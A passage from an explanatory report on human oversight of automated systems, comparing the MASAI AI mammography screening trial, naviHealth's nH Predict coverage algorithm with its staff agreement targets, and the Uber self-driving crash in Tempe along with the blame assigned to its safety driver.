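*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports another randomised trial, in which clinicians diagnosed cases better with AI than with conventional references. It mattered little whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Because the AI system was good at the task, the trial provides little evidence about what happens when the AI fails.

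A stricter version of the remedy hides the AI's opinion from the first readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results. Any examination the AI scored above a set risk threshold went to a consensus conference, even if no radiologist had selected it. The study found this superior to conventional reading. Unlike the heart-sound participants, the radiologists who formed the first opinion didn't have to decide alone whether to abandon it.

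### When a pair beats the better of the two

In all four blocks of the heart-sound trial, doctors and the AI system together did worse than one of them alone. In the first block, the AI alone would have scored 90%, compared with 81.5% for the pair. In the other three, the doctors did better without the AI.

That fits an older and much larger body of evidence. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. The clinicians in Everett and colleagues' study worked with a strong AI system and did no better than that system alone.

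The heart-sound trial breaks the pattern in one respect. From the second block on, the doctors did better than the AI, but the pair still did worse than the doctors alone. A likely reason is that the doctors didn't know they were better and had good reason to trust the AI. Working together can improve on the better of the two only if they make different mistakes and someone can tell which to believe in a given case.

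### How MASAI decided who reads a mammogram

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in south-west Sweden to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the number of readers depended on a risk score, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

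After a radiographer took the images, a program called Transpara, made by ScreenPoint Medical, scored the examination from 1 to 10. The developer had calibrated the scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations would get each score. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two. The second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, which was normal practice in the region. If the software didn't produce a score, the examination got the standard two readings.

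The radiologists saw the AI's risk score for the whole examination from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots on the image, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had read the image without them and switched them on.

A radiologist could clear a woman, recall her for further tests, or send a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. The software flagged about 1% of examinations as extra high risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

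Lång and colleagues broke down the results by score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The last column below uses their assumption that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, and leaves out the consensus meetings.

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Reading time per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 100 hours |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | about 4 hours |
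| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | about 33 minutes |

Most of the saving came from dropping the second reading where it was least likely to find anything.

### What the trial found

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found, false alarms and workload for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the final results on interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Interval cancers are those that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last round.

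| | Screening with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

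The result for interval cancers is less certain. The trial set out to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher than with standard reading. It narrowly succeeded, since the data are compatible with a rate anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases". There were fewer, about 82 compared with 93, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

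Sensitivity also rose, from 73.8% to 80.5%. It measures cancers found at screening as a share of those plus the interval cancers, so it can rise even if no fewer cancers are missed, provided screening finds more tumours that would have caused no symptoms for years. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, and others might never have caused harm.

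Hernström and colleagues give some evidence that early detection explains much of the increase. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the increase was mainly in small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Both groups had the same number of lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are still confined to where they started and are the least likely to become dangerous. Results from later screening rounds are needed to show whether these women have fewer advanced cancers.

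The trial took place in ordinary screening. Swedish public bodies and cancer charities funded it, so it lacks the commercial interest that Anthropic had in its test. But the trial used one brand of mammography machine and one AI system, and one hospital unit read all the examinations. The radiologists also knew which group each examination belonged to, so they may have taken more care when using the method being tested.

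MASAI had no group in which the software decided alone, so it can't directly show whether radiologists and software together did better than either would have alone. Radiologists recalled 861 of the first 39,996 women and found 244 cancers. If the software had recalled the same number by score alone, all of those women would have come from the 2,875 with a score of 10, among whom radiologists found 208 cancers. To match the radiologists' total, the software would have had to rank nearly all of those 208 cancers in its top 861 and also catch at least 36 that the radiologists had missed in the same group. That seems unlikely, so at this recall rate the combination probably did better than the software would have alone.

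### Why reading held up in Sweden

The most important difference between the trials is that Transpara did not fail. MASAI tested how well radiologists work with an AI system that performs as expected, so it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a failure. Comparing the trials does show how much a person's contribution depends on how their work with the AI is organized.

Even very experienced readers can follow wrong AI suggestions when rating mammograms, so mammograms are not simply easier to check than heart sounds. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that the EDPS cites, the suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among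 very experienced ones. The suggestions did not come from a real AI and were wrong unusually often, so these figures don't carry over to a clinic.

In MASAI the radiologists had good reason to take the scores seriously. In earlier studies of the same software version, 87–90% of screen-detected cancers had a score of 10, as did 85% in the trial's first analysis. The heart-sound participants also had a published accuracy figure, but it described a system that no longer existed. A software update can create a milder form of the same problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the trial's version of Transpara with a newer one on Norwegian data. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%. This is an improvement, but a score of 9 no longer carries the same risk, so a hospital that installs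 the update should check whether its rule for single reading still makes sense.

The AI's output also had a different role in each trial. In the heart-sound trial, the output was "normal" or "abnormal", which a doctor could adopt without further work. In the breast-screening trial, it was a risk score, and only about one woman in 14 with a score of 10 had a cancer that screening found, so the radiologist still had to search the image and decide.

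Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to be slower to recall a woman with a low score and quicker to suspect cancer in one with a high score, which would reduce errors in both groups if the scores were sound. But across the whole trial, radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women flagged as extra high risk, although they were instructed to recall all except obvious false alarms. Recalling every flagged woman would have meant hundreds more recalls.

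Training probably helped, though the evidence is mixed. Of the 16 radiologists in MASAI, 14 had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. Nearly half of the heart-sound participants had no professional experience. Yet experience made no measurable difference in the heart-sound trial and gave only partial protection in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

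Feedback may matter more than years of practice. MASAI's radiologists could learn from further tests whether the women they recalled had cancer. Hernström and colleagues think this feedback may explain why the advantage over standard reading grew from 20% in the first analysis to 29% in the whole trial, although chance may have contributed.

The organisers also measured results that no single radiologist could see. They monitored the recall rate throughout, since a fall might mean that readers were missing cancers. They also planned an analysis after 80,000 women, and could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had been as low as 3 per 1,000. The actual rate was 6.1 per 1,000.

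These safeguards were fairly slow. The first count of cancers came in September 2022, 17 months after the trial began. If the software had started giving cancers a score of 3, the women affected would have lost both the second reader and the marks on the image. Unless the recall rate fell far enough for someone to investigate, their only protection would have been one radiologist. That radiologist would have been in a position close to that of Bainbridge's control-room operators, reading examinations of which about one in 5,000 led to a cancer diagnosis.

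### Who answered for each reading

In MASAI, radiologists made every final decision to clear a woman or recall her. Lång and colleagues say that this reduced false alarms and was a practical way to meet medical and legal requirements, because the law on AI as a sole reader was uncertain. The decision to clear or recall therefore had a human in the loop, but nobody approved the risk score before it took effect, and in 92% of cases the score meant that one radiologist read the scan instead of two.

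This concentrated responsibility on fewer people. Under standard reading, two radiologists would both have missed an overlooked cancer. With AI, usually only one would have, and she would have been reading alone because ScreenPoint's software rated the examination as low risk and the screening programme chose to have one person read it. Lång and colleagues had worried that reading alone would make radiologists anxious and lead them to refer more cases to consensus meetings, but the share referred hardly changed (4.0% with AI and 3.9% without).

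No patient depended on the heart-sound participants' answers, so nobody was accountable for errors. Schlicker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that accountability may need to extend to hospitals and developers. A doctor sees one patient at a time and can't easily tell whether the system has started to fail, but a hospital or developer can track its results across thousands of patients. MASAI's organisers did some of this tracking, which supports the proposal, but a trial has a research team and a follow-up plan that an ordinary hospital may lack.

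It is also unclear whether a radiologist needs to read the lowest-risk examinations at all. In the first analysis, women with scores of 1 to 7 accounted for about two-thirds of all readings, 253 of the 617 false alarms and 6 of the 244 cancers. Without those readings, the AI group would still have found 238 cancers, compared with 203 in a standard group of almost the same size. Skipping them would also have avoided the 253 false alarms, so the remaining reasons to keep a human reader are the legal requirement, the six women whose cancers would have been missed, and the risk that the software will one day get worse without anyone noticing. Sweden's trial kept a radiologist on every examination, whereas Utah's pilot lets an AI system renew some prescriptions without a doctor.

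## Insurance reviewers and the nH Predict algorithm

naviHealth, an American company that manages nursing-home care for health insurers, has a program called nH Predict that estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home. For 2023, the company gave its case managers the goal of keeping their patients' stays within 1% of the program's estimates. The radiologists in the Swedish trial had no target for agreeing with their software. At naviHealth, a physician still had to approve every refusal to go on paying, so formally a person made each decision.

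The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run as an alternative to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. Medicare Advantage plans must cover the same services, but they have more freedom to refuse claims, and they save money when a patient leaves early.

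### Frances Walter's 16.6 days

Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the medical news site STAT, traced the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman, through records they obtained. In 2019 she was in a nursing home with a shattered left shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth to manage this kind of care.

nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of 6 million earlier patients. It then produces a six-page report with an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. Walter's estimate was 16.6 days. naviHealth's assessments of whether she still qualified for care referred to the program's predictions repeatedly. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6 days in asserting that she had recovered too well to qualify. On the 17th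 day Security Health Plan stopped paying, having concluded that she could return to the apartment where she lived alone.

According to her medical notes that month, Walter's pain was at the top of the scale, and she could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. While she fought the denial, she spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that Walter was owed thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of treatment. Security Health Plan declined to discuss the case, citing privacy law.

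The medical director misused the program's estimate, regardless of how good the program was. The length of other people's stays can't show that a particular patient has recovered, though it can help a family plan, and several former naviHealth employees told Ross and Herman that the program was useful for understanding what patients were likely to need. Past stays also depend on more than health. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies algorithmic bias at the University of California, Berkeley, told the reporters that some people leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance, and a program trained on their stays will reflect those limits. As of 2023, naviHealth had published no study of how well the program performed.

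### A target for agreeing with the program

UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020. In internal documents, Ross and Herman found targets for keeping patients' stays less than 3% over the program's estimates in 2022 and less than 1% over in 2023. naviHealth added up the days for all of a case manager's patients, so if the program allotted ten patients 100 days in total, the 2023 target was a combined stay of less than 101 days. These targets date from after Walter's stay, so they can't explain her denial.

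That leaves little room on a normal caseload. One case manager had 27 patients when the reporters visited. If the program gave each of them 17 days, the total would be 459 days, and 1% of that is about four and a half days. One patient needing three more weeks, as Walter did, would put the case manager 4.6% over unless other patients left early.

Chance alone would make many conscientious case managers miss the target. Suppose the program's estimates are right on average, but the stays patients need differ from them with a standard deviation of 8 days. The total for 27 patients would have a standard deviation of about 42 days, and a case manager who judged every patient correctly would go over the limit about 46% of the time. Across many thousands of patients these differences mostly cancel out, so a 1% limit makes more sense for a company than for one employee. A naviHealth spokesperson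 said the target was based on company-wide data, but the documents list it among an individual case manager's goals.

The 2023 total also included "short stays", in which patients soon went back to hospital or chose to recover at home. A patient who relapsed and returned to hospital after 3 days of a predicted 17-day stay would therefore have left the case manager with 14 spare days.

Former case managers told Ross and Herman that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. In 2023, naviHealth fired one of them, an occupational therapist named Amber Lynch. She said the company fired her for late paperwork and for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. She also said her supervisor had told her too many of her patients were filing appeals.

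Case managers collected the medical records, ran the program, and either pressed for more care or recommended a denial to a physician. Effective review requires someone with both the authority and a reason to refuse. Case managers did not make the final decision, and the target gave them a reason to agree with the program. If a case manager thought a patient needed two more weeks and got them approved, her own figures suffered. If she recommended a denial instead, the physician couldn't tell whether she was describing the patient's condition or protecting her job. The physician therefore could not rely on her recommendation as a clinical opinion independent of the program.

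### Whether physicians made the decisions

UnitedHealth told Ross and Herman that naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor encouraged employees to do so. It said medical directors make the decisions under Medicare's criteria, not on the basis of "a tool or a performance goal tied to any single quality metric". According to naviHealth, the target was one of several measures, managers did not apply it to any individual patient's care, and they responded to a miss only by looking for the reasons. naviHealth also told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only".

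Even if physicians made every final decision, they may have relied on recommendations that the target had distorted. The documents set the target for case managers. Ross and Herman report no equivalent for physicians, and they have less evidence about them. In 2021 employees complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations to continue care. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior naviHealth manager said the company was unaware of the complaint and trains physicians to read the whole file.

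Christine Huberty, a lawyer who gives free help to older people in Wisconsin, described a similar case to a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony for the Health, Education, Labor & Pensions Subcommittee* (2023). She said that nH Predict gave an 81-year-old man, whom she called Jim, 14.2 to 17.8 days of care, although his doctors had recommended 30. He received a denial on day 16, although his records included the words "Currently not safe to return home with wife". He eventually won on appeal. Huberty acknowledged that people may make all the final decisions, as the company says, but concluded that in Jim's case they had ignored what was in the file.

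Some physicians were willing to depart from the program. Karl Sandin, a rehabilitation doctor in California, told Ross and Herman that naviHealth's physicians usually knew little about his patients and took an adversarial approach. But he often persuaded them to approve care in a rehabilitation hospital. This required someone to bring them the facts and argue, which the target discouraged case managers from doing when a patient was due to leave.

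Sending a case to a physician could make a refusal more likely. Until November 2023, naviHealth's nurses and therapists could not approve rehabilitation for most permanent nursing home residents. They had to send these requests to physicians, who usually refused them, according to one current and one former employee. naviHealth said the cases were medically complex and disputed that physicians almost always refused them, but also said it did not know its own denial rates.

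Most of these accounts come from a few employees, many of them anonymous, and from patients who had a reason to complain. A better test of UnitedHealth's defence would be how often its physicians extended payment beyond the predicted date. Neither UnitedHealth nor its critics have published that figure.

### Whose appeals the 90% figure counts

Social media posts often say nH Predict has a "90% error rate". HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* explains that the number comes from the complaint in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of denied patients appealed, and that about 90% of the appealed denials were overturned. Out of 10,000 denied patients, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 denials may have been better justified, or the patients may have been too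 ill to appeal.

Huberty also gave a 90% figure in her testimony, but hers is the success rate of appeals her agency saw in Wisconsin. People who find a specialist lawyer certainly have better help than most, and they probably have better cases too.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), gives figures with a much broader base. They cover requests to enter a nursing home for skilled care, not decisions to stop paying partway through a stay. In June 2024, according to PALTmed (2026), 19 insurers denied 12% of these requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. So at least 17% of all denials were overturned. Some reversals may reflect records that arrived late rather than a careless first decision.

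naviHealth handled half of the requests. LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, reports that it denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers' own teams and 9% for other contractors. naviHealth may have had harder cases, so the gap alone doesn't show that its program caused more denials. Reversal rates also depend on the kind of care. For inpatient rehabilitation, insurers reversed only 43% of appealed denials, as MedCity News (2026) reports.

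The majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, denied 10.9% of advance requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The increase followed the purchase of naviHealth, but the figures don't isolate the effect of nH Predict. Two people who had worked at naviHealth told Ross and Herman that staff also used the program to screen advance requests until the summer of 2023. naviHealth said only that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions.

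Appeals are a weak remedy for patients. In *Testimony for the United States Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations*, Huberty (2023) testified that patients get two days' notice before coverage ends. An outside contractor reviews the first two appeals. Patients who lose can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, but a decision can take more than a year. The patient, not the insurer, has to supply the medical records. If a patient wins an early appeal, another denial usually follows within days. naviHealth told Ross and Herman that this can happen because an obstacle to going home, such as the lack of a wheelchair ramp, has been removed, or because naviHealth disagrees with the contractor.

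Insurers lose little when they wrongly deny a claim, and they keep the money if the patient gives up. Huberty told senators that a judge who rules for the patient only orders the insurer to pay what it already owed.

### What the court has decided in *Lokken*

The 90% figure comes from *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit filed in Minnesota federal court in November 2023. Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' allegation that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used nH Predict to deny care in breach of their insurance agreements. The plaintiffs also want to represent other patients.

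In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim allowed the breach of contract claims to go ahead, ruling that federal law did not block them. He did not decide whether the allegations were true. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* explains that these claims rest on plan documents that promised members that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions. UnitedHealth wanted the exchange of evidence to begin with whether it had used nH Predict instead of physicians for the named plaintiffs, but the court refused in September 2025.

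In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over more documents, granting all or part of six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of requests, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The subjects include how UnitedHealth built the program, whether it meant the program to replace doctors, and what savings it expected from buying naviHealth, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

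UnitedHealth later asked to add a "filed-rate" defence, based on a rule that limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. In August the plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. By late September 2026 the court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action or whether the program replaced physicians' judgement.

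The case may depend on what counts as a physician's decision. If approval is enough, UnitedHealth has a good defence wherever it can show that a physician gave it. If the plan promised members a physician's own judgement, the court would also have to consider what the physician read and how naviHealth's targets had influenced that judgement.

### Whether the rules reach the targets

American law required individual judgement long before nH Predict. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a judge ruled that nursing-home patients have a right to an individual assessment of their need for physical therapy, and that Medicare cannot allow denials under unauthorised "blanket rules". In April 2023 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, applied a similar principle to software by requiring Medicare Advantage insurers, from 2024, to base decisions about medical necessity on the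 specific patient's circumstances. CMS told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use a program to predict a length of stay but may not end payment because of that prediction alone. A qualified clinician must reassess the patient first.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified clinician to deny care as medically unnecessary. It also bars insurers from using software that relies solely on data about groups of patients. But federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so the Act probably does little for patients like Walter and mainly protects Californians with other kinds of insurance.

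Under either rule, an insurer could not end someone's care just because nH Predict estimated 16.6 days. But both rules apply to decisions about individual patients and don't directly restrict how an insurer appraises its staff. A physician could read the file, give reasons specific to the patient and sign the denial without knowing that a case manager had decided not to argue for a longer stay. European law can treat a score as the decision itself if a company relies on it heavily enough, but compliance with the American rules still depends on what the clinician does.

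Toby Edelman, a lawyer at the Center for Medicare Advocacy, argues that building an algorithm into performance goals violates *Fox v. Bowen*, because an assessment isn't individual if the algorithm sets the number of days. naviHealth replies that its physicians assess each patient individually. Patients' files alone are unlikely to settle the dispute, because they may not show that a case manager dropped an argument for more care. Staff appraisals and internal messages are better evidence.

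CMS could check whether a target influenced decisions by comparing the dates when payment ended with the dates the program predicted. If clinicians were judging independently, the gaps between those dates should vary about as much as patients' recoveries do. If payment nearly always ended on the predicted day, the clinicians were probably deferring to the program. CMS could also bar insurers from evaluating staff on how closely their patients' stays match a prediction.

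Insurers would still need a way to control waste. For decades nursing homes made money by keeping patients as long as possible, sometimes billing Medicare for care they never gave. An insurer could have a second clinician review a sample of finished stays without seeing the program's estimate. The clinician would count patients who left too early as well as those who stayed too long, whereas under naviHealth's target only days over the estimate counted against a case manager.

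## Automated driving from the Tempe crash to Britain's 2024 Act

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if it made a mistake. Her job was human-on-the-loop monitoring because the car could act without her approval, whereas naviHealth's physicians had to approve a denial before it took effect. Vasquez is the only person convicted over the death.

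Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead makes a company, and generally not the person in the driving seat, responsible for how a car drives once the government has authorised the car to drive itself.

### What the software detected

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the events from the car's data. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but the software kept changing how it classified her.

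| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
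| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company used motorised dummies to train its drivers to watch for jaywalkers, so Uber knew that people crossed roads this way.

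### The braking that Uber had disabled

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay was also meant to let the driver take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

After that second, the software would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision altogether within Uber's braking limit of about 0.7 g. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

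Braking could have made the impact much less severe. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of collision. Police tests showed that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road. If the brakes took 0.3 seconds to take hold, full braking would have cut the impact speed to below 20 mph, a speed at which most pedestrians survive being hit.

The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The automatic braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

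Uber had a technical reason for switching these systems off. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and there was no way to prioritize conflicting commands to the brakes. Before the crash, Uber relied on the driver instead of fixing these problems. Afterward, it changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities between the commands, so both systems could run together.

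### What the driver was doing

While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted about five.

Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at that time. Her lawyers later said she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat (Newsday, 2023). The inward-facing camera did not capture the phone, but on either account she wasn't watching the road.

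The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor both the road and the software as the probable cause.

### What the board found about Uber's supervision

The NTSB also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed to the crash. The division testing the cars had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. Cameras filmed every driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

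About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car to log the software's behaviour on a laptop. Uber decided that the driver could do the logging on a simpler tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. The change removed a second person who could watch the road and who might have objected to a television show playing in the car. It also gave the driver a reason to look away from the road. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed cameras to monitor the driver. If the driver looked away for several seconds, the system sent an immediate alert to the car and a report to a supervisor.

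Arizona required little of companies testing automated cars. Those testing cars with nobody inside had to declare that they met certain conditions. Uber had a driver in the car, so it didn't have to submit even that declaration.

The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He noted that Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times without disaster. Uber had removed the second employee while its cars seemed to be performing well. Both had become complacent, but Uber could have noticed this from its data.

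### Who faced charges

Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, passed the case to prosecutors in neighbouring Yavapai County because Maricopa County had once taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber (Jones Day, *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash*, 2019). In March 2019 the Yavapai prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part (KQED, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). She returned the case to Maricopa County to decide about the driver (Los Angeles Times, 2019). The NTSB published its findings on Uber's supervision eight months later.

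Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was a matter of time.

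Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme (Meyer, 2019), but only Vasquez got a criminal record.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared this to wrongly blaming a person who had limited control over an automated system. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

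The idea grew out of aviation. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) describes how an autopilot and other software control a modern airliner for most of its flight, while American regulations keep the pilots legally responsible throughout. One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The pilots made serious errors, but because of automation they had little practice at this kind of flying, and they had to take control in a crisis.

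Elish had noted in an earlier conference abstract that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people that human judgement can always overrule the machine. At Tempe, Uber used that assumption as a reason to do without other safeguards.

Vasquez fits the description only partly. She had a brake pedal, a steering wheel and an unobstructed view, and she knew that Uber banned phones at the wheel. Unlike the Air France pilots, who were trying to control their plane, she wasn't looking at the road. The well-documented decline of vigilance explains why a monitor's mind wanders, but it's a weaker excuse for watching a show that began streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road. Her 73 uneventful trips may have encouraged the habit, but she still chose to break the rule.

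It was therefore fair to blame her for something. The concept fits Tempe better as a criticism of how the blame was divided. The crash required both a driver who wasn't looking and a car that would neither brake nor warn her in time. Uber chose to run the car that way, and had evidence from 18 other drivers that inattention was likely. Her fault doesn't reduce Uber's, but when a prosecutor says she had "one job", it is easy to forget that Uber designed that job and left it unsupervised.

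### The liability sponge

Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, in the Harvard Journal of Law and Technology's Digest, calls a person in Vasquez's position a "liability sponge" and argues that the negligent homicide charge against her excused the automation's failures. It attributes the crash to the software's failure to classify Herzberg, whereas the NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and the software's limits as a risk that Uber had managed badly.

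His legal argument doesn't depend on that point. A company accused of negligence may cite its human reviewer as proof that it took care, but the reviewer's presence can also be evidence against it. If the reviewer had no realistic chance of catching the error, the company had taken no effective precaution. If the company also knew how badly people perform at such a task, the harm was foreseeable.

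Htin bases this on the Learned Hand formula, an American test named after a judge. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size:

B < P × L

Suppose a fatal crash costs $10 million, a second employee in every Tempe car costs $2 million a year, and paying someone to watch a sample of the recordings Uber already had costs $50,000 a year. On these invented figures, the second employee is worth the cost only if they cut the yearly chance of such a crash by more than 20 percentage points, while watching the recordings is worth it for a cut of just half a point. A court might therefore excuse Uber for removing the second employee but not for ignoring its recordings.

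The formula can also help the company. If a hospital buys software to find tumours that no doctor can see, the burden of checking its findings, B, is enormous, and failing to check may not be negligent. Htin therefore wants courts to ask whether the deployer designed a workable job for the reviewer. For example, the deployer might have to show reviewers when the system is uncertain and train them on its failures. He also wants courts to presume the developer negligent after an unexplained harm unless it can show that it followed a recognised safety standard. These are proposals for changing the law, and because Uber settled, no court tested a similar argument over the Tempe crash.

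In civil cases, the human supervisor also shields the company less than the term "liability sponge" suggests. American employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so Herzberg's family could have sued Uber even if Vasquez had been entirely at fault. The problem is more serious in criminal cases and when the person supervising the machine isn't an employee, such as the private owner of a car with driver assistance.

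### How Britain's Act reassigns responsibility

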